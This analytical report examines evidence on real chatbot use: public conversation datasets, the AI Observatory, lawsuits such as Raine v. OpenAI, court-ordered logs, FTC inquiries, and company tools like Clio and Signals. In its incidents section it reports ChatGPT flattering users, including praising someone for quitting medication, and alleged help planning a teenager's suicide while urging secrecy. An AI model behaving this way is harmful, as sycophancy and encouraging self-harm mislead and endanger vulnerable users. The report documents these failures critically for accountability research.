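Real collections differ in much the same way as the invented ones. Yan and colleagues compared the shares of messages that OpenAI's automatic moderation tool flagged as toxic:

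| Collection | Users' messages flagged | Chatbots' messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| ShareChat | 2.9% | 3.2% |

WildChat's users were twice as likely to type something toxic as people who later shared their conversations. Yan and colleagues note that people may behave better than usual when they know researchers are recording them. Mollaeefar and colleagues attribute the amount of toxic conversation in WildChat to its chatbot being free and requiring no account, which evidently outweighed any such effect. People who press a share button, by contrast, have usually decided that the conversation is fit for someone else to see.

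The true rate for private use may well lie between ShareChat's 2.9% and WildChat's 6.05%, but that would follow only if ShareChat's figure were too low and WildChat's too high. The collections also cover different years and models. A provider could check the rate by running the same moderation tool on a random sample of its own logs.

### The AI Observatory

In August 2026 researchers from Stanford, MIT and other institutions released the AI Observatory, the most ambitious attempt so far to combine such collections. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student and one of the project's two leaders, told MIT Technology Review that there was "no independent source to corroborate" what companies publish about the use of their chatbots. The Observatory is meant to be such a source. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that it covers 24,521 conversations, with 85,633 pairs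 of prompts and answers, between about 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025.

The conversations come from seven existing datasets. Three are WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. Another three, ShareGPT, AI Archive and a set of shared Grok chats, consist of conversations that people published or passed on. The seventh is data from the National Internet Observatory, a research project whose volunteers let it record what they do online. Guo describes all of this data as collected with users' consent, which is generous for the shared conversations because some people understood little about the links.

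The researchers labelled both single messages and whole conversations for 145 features, such as the subject, the purpose, the form of the answer and whether the content was sensitive. They published the labels but not the conversations. Other researchers can search and count the labels without another copy of the text going into circulation, but they have to use the original datasets to read the text.

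MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) reports, in its account of Guo's article, that conversation topics differed greatly between models. People used Anthropic's models more for coding, Gemini more for socialising and role play, and ChatGPT more for homework. They used Grok heavily for news and politics, and most of the misinformation was also in Grok conversations. But people had chosen to share at least some of the Grok conversations, so part of this pattern may come from which conversations they shared.

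The Observatory's researchers also tracked how WildChat changed between 2023 and 2025. Its conversations became longer and contained more small talk, and the chatbots mentioned less often that they were chatbots. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people increasingly treat chatbots as companions. That is plausible, but WildChat's users in 2025 may have differed from those in 2023. By 2025 good models were available free elsewhere, and people who still came to a research website may have had particular reasons, such as wanting to stay anonymous. Sensitive exchanges became rarer over the same period, perhaps because the models had stronger safeguards.

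Anthropic publishes a regular Economic Index, which describes the tasks people do with Claude. The Observatory reproduced Anthropic's method for selecting work-related conversations and applied it to its own collection. The method removed 48% of the conversations, or nearly 11,800. This result attracted the most attention.

MINT Research gives these figures for what the removed conversations contained:

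| Subject | Conversations removed by the filter | Anthropic's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Health and relationships | 44.2% | 31.2% |
| Harassment and hate | 27.5% | 5.66% |
| Sexual content | 16.7% | 2.4% |

The first column gives rates only for the half of the collection that the filter removed. The second could describe either Claude conversations that Anthropic analysed or the Observatory conversations that passed the filter. If it describes the Observatory conversations, harassment and hate appeared in about 16% of the whole collection (48% × 27.5% plus 52% × 5.66%), and sexual content in about 9%. Someone who saw only the half that passed the filter would then underestimate harassment and hate by a factor of almost three. If the second column describes Anthropic's own conversations, the comparison is much less informative, because it mixes the effect of the filter with the difference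 between Claude's users and those of other chatbots.

### Omission, skewed data, or both?

Companies are partly responsible for the gap between public collections and company reports. When the Observatory's researchers applied the filter to a fixed set of conversations, it removed half of them, so the loss can't be due to anything unusual about Claude's users. The method was designed to study work, and it leaves out most of what worries people about chatbots.

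But Anthropic had a reason to use it, since erotic stories don't help an economist learn which jobs AI affects. The company told Guo that its reports follow its research teams' specific questions and that independent research matters. OpenAI did not respond. Anthropic was also open about non-work use, classifying only 46% of conversations with Claude as work in its January 2026 index. Still, journalists or lawmakers can easily mistake an economic index for a description of everything people do with Claude if it is the most detailed source available.

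The filter would also remove a different share of real Claude traffic. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* cites Anthropic's figures for February 2026, when computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude conversations. In the Post's sample of WildChat, coding made up 7%. A collection with so much less technical work will lose more to a work filter. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* argues that public datasets lean towards casual use and may not reflect how most people use AI. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but it is very probably right that the datasets in the Observatory lean that way.

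OpenAI's figures are even further from the public ones. De Vynck reports in *ChatGPT’s most searched* that games and role play accounted for just 0.4% in OpenAI's first detailed study of ChatGPT use. The Post put creative writing and role play together at 21% of WildChat. The categories don't match, and ordinary story-writing must account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

Selection bias affects OpenAI's figure too. According to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*, the study excluded logged-out users, users under 18, deleted or banned accounts, and anyone who had opted out of having their conversations used for training. Most of these exclusions have good privacy reasons, but they also remove teenagers, people OpenAI banned for what they typed, and those who care most about keeping their conversations private. All three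 groups could easily have more sensitive conversations than the average adult with default settings.

Both explanations account for part of the gap, but outsiders cannot tell how much each contributes. The Observatory's sample is small, at about five conversations per user, and Guo notes that people may hold back sensitive conversations when they donate. Such withholding would make the Observatory's rates of sexual content too low, while WildChat's anonymous users would make its rates too high.

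A company could largely settle the matter with data it already has. It could label a random sample of all its conversations, including those from logged-out and banned users, with the Observatory's 145 features and publish the totals. Researchers could then estimate r for each subject by comparing the company's rates with those in the public collections. This would make even a skewed collection like WildChat much easier to interpret.

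## Incidents, lawsuits and official inquiries

Some private conversations become public because something went wrong. A user posts a screenshot, a family reads a dead relative's chats, or a court orders a company to hand over its records. Outsiders can then learn far more about one conversation than they could from a survey or prompt audit, but they usually hear of it because it was unusual.

### Two faults in the spring of 2025

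On 14 May 2025, Grok began making unprompted remarks about "white genocide" in its replies on X. The replies were public, so users noticed within hours that other people were getting the same odd answer. Anyone could search for the phrase, read the questions Grok had been asked and count the replies.

The next day xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the hidden instructions a company adds to every conversation. It did not name the person responsible, but it began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could look for later changes.

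Less than three weeks earlier, on 25 April, OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were talking to, and the chatbot began to flatter people to an absurd degree. Users posted screenshots, including one in which ChatGPT praised somebody for giving up their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

People spotted both faults quickly, but with ChatGPT they were lucky that the flattery was so obvious. They might have mistaken a milder version for politeness. The screenshots of ChatGPT were also weaker evidence than Grok's replies, because a user can fake a screenshot or crop out the message in which they asked for praise.

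Nobody could tell from the screenshots how many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users had received bad advice along with the compliments. OpenAI could have estimated the number from its logs, but its public accounts of the episode did not include an estimate.

Only the companies could explain the causes, and OpenAI's explanation was much fuller than xAI's. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another part of the training that had limited flattery. Its automated tests and a trial with a small share of users gave good results. A few expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Outsiders could not have learned any of this from chats, however many they read, nor could they tell from Grok's public replies who had changed its instructions.

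### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents searched his devices and spent ten days reading thousands of messages he had exchanged with ChatGPT since September 2024, according to The Independent. They needed no legal authority to do this. In August 2025 they sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court and quoted the conversations in their complaint, so the public can read those passages.

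In their *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers, Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues (2025), allege that ChatGPT helped Adam plan his death and urged him to hide his intentions from his family. They write that OpenAI's role "would have remained hidden forever" if his parents had not searched his devices.

They also allege that OpenAI had ample warning. By their count, its systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, yet the last photograph Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk. The lawyers present these scores as OpenAI's own records but do not explain, in the part of the complaint that lists them, how they obtained them. If they ran the messages through OpenAI's publicly available moderation tool after Adam's death, the scores would show only what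 OpenAI could have detected, rather than what it knew at the time.

OpenAI based its defence on the same chats. In November 2025 it argued that a full reading of them showed ChatGPT had not caused the death (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it.

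Both sides' descriptions of the chats could be accurate. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times, but a message urging him to call a helpline would also count as a mention. A judge or jury can read the chats in context, whereas the public mostly has the passages each side selected. Even someone who read the complete log could not tell from it what Adam would have done without ChatGPT.

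The lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing the update of 25 April, which came out two weeks after Adam died. Earlier versions may well have flattered people too, but the quotation is not proof that they did.

OpenAI's published safety tests support the family's case more. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in single-question tests, but 73.5% in tests that ran over several turns. The longer tests may have been harder in other ways, but the gap suggests that a prompt audit that uses only single questions could miss the kind of failure the Raines describe.

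On 3 February 2026 a judge grouped the case with 11 other suits over ChatGPT and paused them all until a new judge was assigned to coordinate them, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists four more suits that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law filed in October and expects to join the same proceeding.

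These suits could expose internal documents through discovery, when each side must give the other relevant evidence. But courts let companies keep much of that evidence confidential, and many cases never reach trial. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families who had sued over harm to their children, including deaths. Settling may be best for a grieving family, but when a case settles, the public usually sees only the allegations.

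### The order for 20 million chat logs

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They needed conversations from a large number of users to find out how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles.

In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, with details that identified users removed. OpenAI had drawn the conversations at random from the period between December 2022 and November 2024. Wang refused to reconsider in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The news organisations' lawyers and the experts they hire may examine the conversations for the lawsuit, but a protective order prevents them from publishing the conversations or passing them to reporters for stories.

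OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. It offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant ones. The judges replied that the other conversations mattered too, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for. They considered users' privacy adequately protected by the removal of identifying details, the protective order and the small size of the sample compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI holds.

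This answer is reasonable for a single lawsuit, but the privacy objection has some merit. Each log is a complete conversation, and removing names does not always hide who wrote it. The users are not parties to the case, and few would have known there was anything to object to. One user tried to intervene in 2025 to oppose an earlier order requiring OpenAI to preserve deleted chats, but Wang denied his request.

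A random sample of this size would be better for studying how people use chatbots than anything described in the previous section. It has none of the selection bias that comes from asking people to donate their chats, although it presumably lacks chats that users had already deleted. If 0.5% of the conversations were about politics, the sample would contain 100,000 political conversations. But the experts with access are allowed to use it only for the dispute over newspaper articles.

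In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search the chatbot's output for their work (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting its users (24matins, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*, 2026). If the accusations are true, even a court order may not give outsiders a reliable record when only the company knows what records exist. At the start of November the parties were waiting for the judge to rule on whether any of the main claims could be decided without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

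### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can order companies to answer questions for a general study without suing them. On 11 September 2025 it used this power, under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, to send orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

The orders concerned chatbots that act as companions, especially for children and teenagers. The FTC asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they approve chatbot characters, how they test for harm before and after release, and what they do with personal information from conversations. The companies could answer most of these questions without handing over anyone's chats, so FTC staff would mainly read descriptions of company practices.

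Companies' answers to the FTC are not public, and the law restricts what the agency may disclose of their trade secrets and confidential business information. It can publish a general report, as it did in January 2025, about a year after it began studying partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies (FTC, 2025). A similar report on companion chatbots could be very useful if the FTC asked every company for the same figures, such as the share of teenage users whose chats set off a self-harm warning.

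In October 2026 the commission took the more forceful step of subpoenaing OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent safety incidents, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links the subpoenas to growing public concern about the most advanced models, a much wider subject than companion chatbots.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

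On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then died by suicide. Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's chats about gun violence, and the company had banned the account without telling the police. After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the police itself and said the chats had not met its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The public learned of the earlier warning from the Wall Street Journal.

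OpenAI's staff saw the conversations in June 2025 under the company's own rules, but the police heard about them only after the attack. In August 2025, the company said that it flagged messages in which users threatened other people but did not refer self-harm conversations to the police, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025).

British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The province's central allegation is that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. The province bases this allegation on what whistleblowers told the Journal. It wants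 damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Witnesses to the shooting had announced another 30 lawsuits a few weeks earlier. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

Cases like this one can establish what a provider knew, which is important for liability. OpenAI is asking a court to dismiss a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The claim that it could not have known is harder to make when the company had flagged and banned the account. In a California suit, a woman says OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass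 Casualty Weapons" activity, but never warned her or the others named in his chats (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*). A company may therefore face less liability if it looks at fewer conversations.

A court can decide whether OpenAI should have called the police about this attacker, but it is poorly placed to set the reporting threshold for everyone. Hypothetically, a provider might ban 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, with five of those users planning an attack. Reporting all of them would give the police five vital warnings, along with the names of 9,995 other people, such as novelists, angry teenagers and people who were briefly upset. Whether that is worth doing depends on the real numbers, which a lawsuit about one attacker may not reveal.

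### How much a case can prove

A chat log is very good evidence that a chatbot gave a particular answer. Showing that the answer caused a death is much harder, partly because so many people use chatbots. The court's file includes an OpenAI figure of 67.7 million weekly ChatGPT users in the United States in August 2025, cited by the lawyers who asked for the California suits to be grouped together. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users die by suicide at that rate, roughly 9,500 of them will do so each year even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone, and some will have talked to it about their plans.

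A jury can still look at what ChatGPT told one person and when, and conclude that it made a difference in that case. But the calculation means that nobody can use the number of lawsuits to show that chatbots are deadly or safe overall. Lawsuits leave out the people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide.

The number of cases is also a poor guide to how many people were harmed. Before a case reaches court, somebody has to find the conversation, connect it to the harm and persuade a lawyer that the claim is worth bringing. Adam Raine's parents could get into his devices, but other parents may not be able to. Deaths and shootings are also far more likely to lead to lawsuits than lost friendships or months of bad sleep.

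Collecting cases outside the courts does not solve this. The Human Line Project, whose donated logs of delusional conversations were discussed in the previous section, had almost 450 stories by June 2026, most of them involving ChatGPT. But *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) notes that ChatGPT also had more than 900 million weekly users. It would therefore probably dominate such a collection even if it were no worse than its competitors. OpenAI, by contrast, bases its estimates of distress among its users on its own logs.

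Lawmakers nevertheless often have to act on individual cases because they have little other evidence. Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. At the same hearing, the American Psychological Association's chief of psychology called for urgent action to protect children, while acknowledging in a footnote that several of the studies he cited were preprints or preliminary data (Prinstein (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*). Asking Congress to wait for perfect figures when a child had died would have been unreasonable. But while lawmakers can learn from a case that a safeguard failed once, they also need to know how often it fails in order to choose between a warning label and a ban.

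Some of the new laws require companies to disclose more information. Under California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, companies must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified for a similar bill in Washington State, told Mills Rodrigo that he welcomed the quick action but wished for "more data transparency from the big model companies".

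### Harms that nobody reports

Slow changes in political opinion are unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. Even if a chatbot's passing remarks swung a close election, no voter could show that they had changed her vote, and she might not consider herself harmed if they had. The losing candidate would have a motive to sue, but would probably never learn of the conversations.

Public officials can sue without waiting for a victim to come forward. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general (chief legal officers) of eight American states sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about the safety of its products. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. Bernard and Hendrix find that the eight complaints share long identical passages and cover subjects ranging from suicide and delusions to poor tax advice. An attorney general could in principle bring the same kind of claim against a company that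 promised neutral answers and secretly slanted them, but someone would first have to suspect the slant.

In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems' answers. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the proposal as a response to alleged political bias. The commission could demand internal documents and perhaps chat logs that no researcher can get. But the president appoints its members, so the government in power would strongly influence which answers count as biased, and the opposition could not check the same conversations itself.

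## What companies report from their own logs

A chatbot provider already has the logs, so it doesn't need donated conversations or a court order. It could count how many people asked about a candidate last week and check what the chatbot told them. But users send far more messages than staff could read, and most users would not want staff reading theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have language models read samples of conversations, and then publish totals. Google has studied 15 million interactions with its AI products in a similar way, according to The Context Window Podcast.

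### How Anthropic's tool works

Anthropic published its tool in 2024 under the name Clio and now calls it Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, in *Clio*, illustrate the method with conversations from WildChat, which anyone can read. In one of them, a user asked why their crew in Jailbreak, a game on the Roblox platform, would want to play ranked matches when the top crews were online. The tool processes such a conversation in six steps:

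1. Claude answers a fixed set of questions about the conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Ordinary software handles simple questions, such as the number of messages. For the Roblox conversation, Claude wrote one sentence saying that the user wanted reasons to play against top crews. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Software turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then sorts the sentences into groups, sometimes thousands of them.
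3. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of the sentences in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description. The Roblox question landed in "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings".
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group that still contains private information.
6. The tool combines the groups into broader ones. At the top level, the Roblox question belonged to "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment".

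An analyst sees each group's title, description and number of conversations. Someone who looked only at the top level would not guess that it included a question about Roblox. This lack of detail helps privacy but limits what anyone can learn.

Anthropic counts information as private if it could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. When Tamkin and colleagues ran the tool on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. They estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, so a million would cost about $490.

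These protections apply to research, but when Anthropic uses the same tool to catch abuse, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and it can trace results back to accounts. A few authorised employees may then read flagged conversations. Anthropic used this method to find a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke its rules. Before the 2024 US election, staff searched conversations about politics for misuse, and most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaign material. Anthropic's staff can therefore trace an unusual total to the conversations behind it, which nobody outside the company can do.

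### How far to trust the groups

Anthropic's staff compared 200 of Claude's summaries with the original conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where Claude left out some of the user's requests. In a larger test, Claude wrote 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages, and the tool assigned 94% of them to the right subject. That share fell to 84% on a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's tendency to avoid writing realistic examples.

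The researchers tested whether Claude can tell what a conversation was about. They did not test whether it can tell how a user felt or whether the chatbot behaved badly. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing the accuracy figures for such questions.

It also explains how a badly chosen question can produce nonsense. If a researcher asks what attitude each user has to running, Claude will produce one even for someone who only wanted book recommendations. Similarly, if researchers ask what the chatbot did wrong and don't offer "nothing" as an answer, every conversation ends up in a group that describes a fault.

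Claude also tends to exaggerate when it names the groups, partly because its instructions slightly favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. It can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different groups. Each conversation also goes into only one group, although about 10% of conversations with Claude cover several subjects. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories for counting and the groups for understanding what those categories contain. It says the groups cannot support "strong claims about the prevalence of different harms".

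A critic could easily pick out alarming titles from such data, and a defender of the company could reply that few conversations carry them, but neither would have a reliable figure for how many do. Rare harms may not appear at all, because the minimum group size that protects users also removes anything that happened to only a few of them.

### What people use ChatGPT for

OpenAI mostly uses fixed categories to classify ChatGPT use. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied the product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. They ran automated classifiers on about 1.1 million sampled conversations. Work-related messages grew steadily, but non-work messages grew faster, rising from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Practical guidance, writing and searches for information made up nearly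 80% of conversations, while relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages.

To learn how use differed between occupations, the researchers also had to combine ChatGPT data with information about people's jobs, which they did in a secure environment called a data clean room. An outside vendor held the data and ran only queries approved in advance, according to Harvard's D3, a research institute. The clean room returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. This allowed the researchers to find, without seeing any one person's job next to their messages, that people in highly paid professions used ChatGPT more for work.

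In February 2026 OpenAI turned this work into a regular publication, Signals. The first release used 100,000 messages a month, and version 3.0, released on 26 October 2026, uses a million. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, software for the first release removed personal information and separated each message from the user's account. GPT-5 mini, a small language model, then labelled each message, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and no researcher read the text.

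Version 3.0 has 23 labels, such as translation or fiction, in seven broader topics. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 spreadsheets and reported these changes:

| Share of consumer messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
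| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work (any topic) | 51.6% | 32.2% |

The share of work messages in the last row can fall even when people send more of them, as happened in the earlier study. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also leaves out employer-managed accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, and some work use has probably moved to them.

How OpenAI samples messages also affects the results. For the 2025 paper, researchers chose conversations at random and then took one message from each. For Signals, OpenAI samples messages directly. Suppose 99 people each send one message asking for a recipe, and one person sends 101 messages about loneliness in a single conversation. The first method would put loneliness at about 1% of messages, and the second at about half. Both methods are legitimate, but they measure different things, and a few very heavy users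 can greatly change the second result.

### Differential privacy and epsilon

OpenAI adds random noise to the Signals figures before publishing them, because exact totals can reveal what one person asked. For example, a provider might report that 40 people in a small town asked a chatbot about HIV tests in May. If one new resident arrives, nothing else changes, and the June figure is 41, a neighbour can work out that the newcomer asked about HIV tests.

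Differential privacy prevents this by making the published figure slightly wrong on purpose. The provider might publish 42 in May and 39 in June, and the neighbour could no longer tell whether the newcomer was in the data. The mathematical guarantee is:

**Probability of a result with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability of that result without it**

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number the provider chooses. If epsilon is 0, the results are equally likely whether or not the person's data is included, so the figures reveal nothing about anyone but are useless. A larger epsilon gives more accurate figures and less privacy.

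The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise drawn from a bell-like curve called the Laplace distribution, whose width is 1 divided by epsilon. Suppose each person can change the count by at most one, and the neighbour starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the newcomer asked about the test. The table shows how sure the neighbour could become after seeing one published count, and how large the noise would usually be.

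| Epsilon | Neighbour's greatest possible certainty | Size of the noise, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | Up to 30 |
| 1 | 73% | Up to 3 |
| 5 | 99% | Less than 1 |

With an epsilon of 1, the town's 40 users would normally appear as a number between 37 and 43. The same noise makes no practical difference to a count of roughly 214,000 messages about writing in a monthly sample of a million. Differential privacy therefore makes small totals much less accurate, relative to their size, than large ones.

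The privacy guarantee weakens as a provider publishes more. If it releases two counts about the same people, each with an epsilon of 1, the combined epsilon can be as high as 2, which is why statisticians speak of a privacy budget. A count also needs more noise to hide a person who contributes several messages to it.

*ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI set the privacy parameter epsilon at 1 for July to September 2026 and used a higher, less protective value for earlier months. OpenAI also withholds any figure based on 100 or fewer messages after weighting.

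Anthropic does not use differential privacy for the groups its tool produces, because adding a measured amount of noise to a sentence about what people discussed is much harder than adding it to a count. Instead, it relies on several layers of filtering and tests whether they work. This lets it publish richer descriptions, but without a mathematical limit on what they might reveal. Leaving out small numbers does not always hide them. If 70% of the 100 conversations in a group show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration, a reader can work out that one conversation is missing. Anthropic accepts this as long as nobody can connect that conversation to an identifiable person.

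### Emotional use

Most of these publications are about work and everyday tasks. OpenAI has published less about harm, but what it has published is more informative than anything outsiders could have produced.

In March 2025 researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for emotional cues, such as a user treating ChatGPT as a friend, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, a pattern that an average across all users would have hidden.

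The researchers also ran a four-week trial with 981 people. They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, whichever version they had. The voices had mixed effects, and any early advantage over text shrank among people who used them heavily.

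The trial could not explain the link with time, which is the result people are most likely to remember. Participants chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum, so the link may exist because lonely people talked more. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show how they would have felt without it. Still, few other studies have combined a company's logs with a survey and a randomised trial. An outside team could have run the trial, but only OpenAI could check how common emotional use was among ordinary users.

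### Estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so small percentages amount to a lot of people:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of users | Share of messages |
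|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The user counts can't be added together, since one person may show several signs. The two suicide figures are also based on different definitions. The share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

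Like the number of lawsuits, the estimates do not show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill or suicidal, or how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share of users showing signs of suicidal planning would be 0.15% if the same people showed them every week, and 7.8% if they were different people each week and the set of users did not change. OpenAI could find out which figure is closer to the truth by following accounts over time.

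Even the weekly figures are uncertain, because a detector that makes few mistakes can still give a badly wrong estimate of how common something rare is. Suppose that 1,000 of a million users show signs of suicidal planning, and a detector finds 900 of them but wrongly flags 600 of the other 999,000. It would flag 1,500 users, or 0.15%, when the true share is 0.1%, and two in five of those flags would be false alarms. If 3,000 users showed signs instead, a detector that found only half of them and raised no false alarms would also give 0.15%, when the true share is 0.3%.

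OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote and compares it to testing for a rare disease. It also warns that its estimates may change considerably as its methods improve. But it did not publish how often its detector misses cases or raises false alarms, which readers would need to judge how far off the estimates might be.

The definition can affect the result even more than the classifier does. In an analysis of WildChat, the same classifier applied to the same conversations put the share about mental health at 4.9% under a broad definition and about 0.2% under a narrow one that required users to seek help explicitly, according to the medical information service epocrates.

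OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 gave about 65% fewer inadequate answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It did not report what share of answers had been inadequate before. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. If each of the 1.2 million users received one answer that mattered, 84,000 answers a week would still be inadequate in the first case and 8,400 in the second. OpenAI therefore gave a rough figure for the number of people concerned and the change in the fault rate (p in the earlier formula), but not the rate itself.

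The company did publish absolute scores for more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide that were meant to provoke failures. Its automated graders rated 91% of the new model's answers acceptable, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. Because the conversations were deliberately difficult, these scores don't apply to ordinary use. Clinicians who compared answers also preferred the new model to the older GPT-4o. But they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether an answer was acceptable, so people could still dispute the results even if the sample were perfect.

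In February 2026, OpenAI announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. In May, it wrote that signs of danger can be "subtle, spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations", which suggests that it had been missing some. If better detection raises the next estimate, that won't necessarily mean more users are in crisis. OpenAI has already cautioned that future figures may not be comparable with those from 2025.

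### Who and what the figures leave out

Signals, the main public dataset on ChatGPT, began with much the same exclusions as OpenAI's 2025 study, including minors, banned accounts and people who had opted out of training. These exclusions cover the kinds of user involved in the two best-known cases of alleged harm from ChatGPT. Adam Raine was 16, so his months of conversations would have been left out if he had given his real age. Conversations from the account that OpenAI banned eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting would also have been left out. OpenAI did not say whether its estimates of users in crisis have the same exclusions.

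Anthropic's original study left out business customers and everyone who used Claude through an API, including users of other companies' chatbots that run on Claude.

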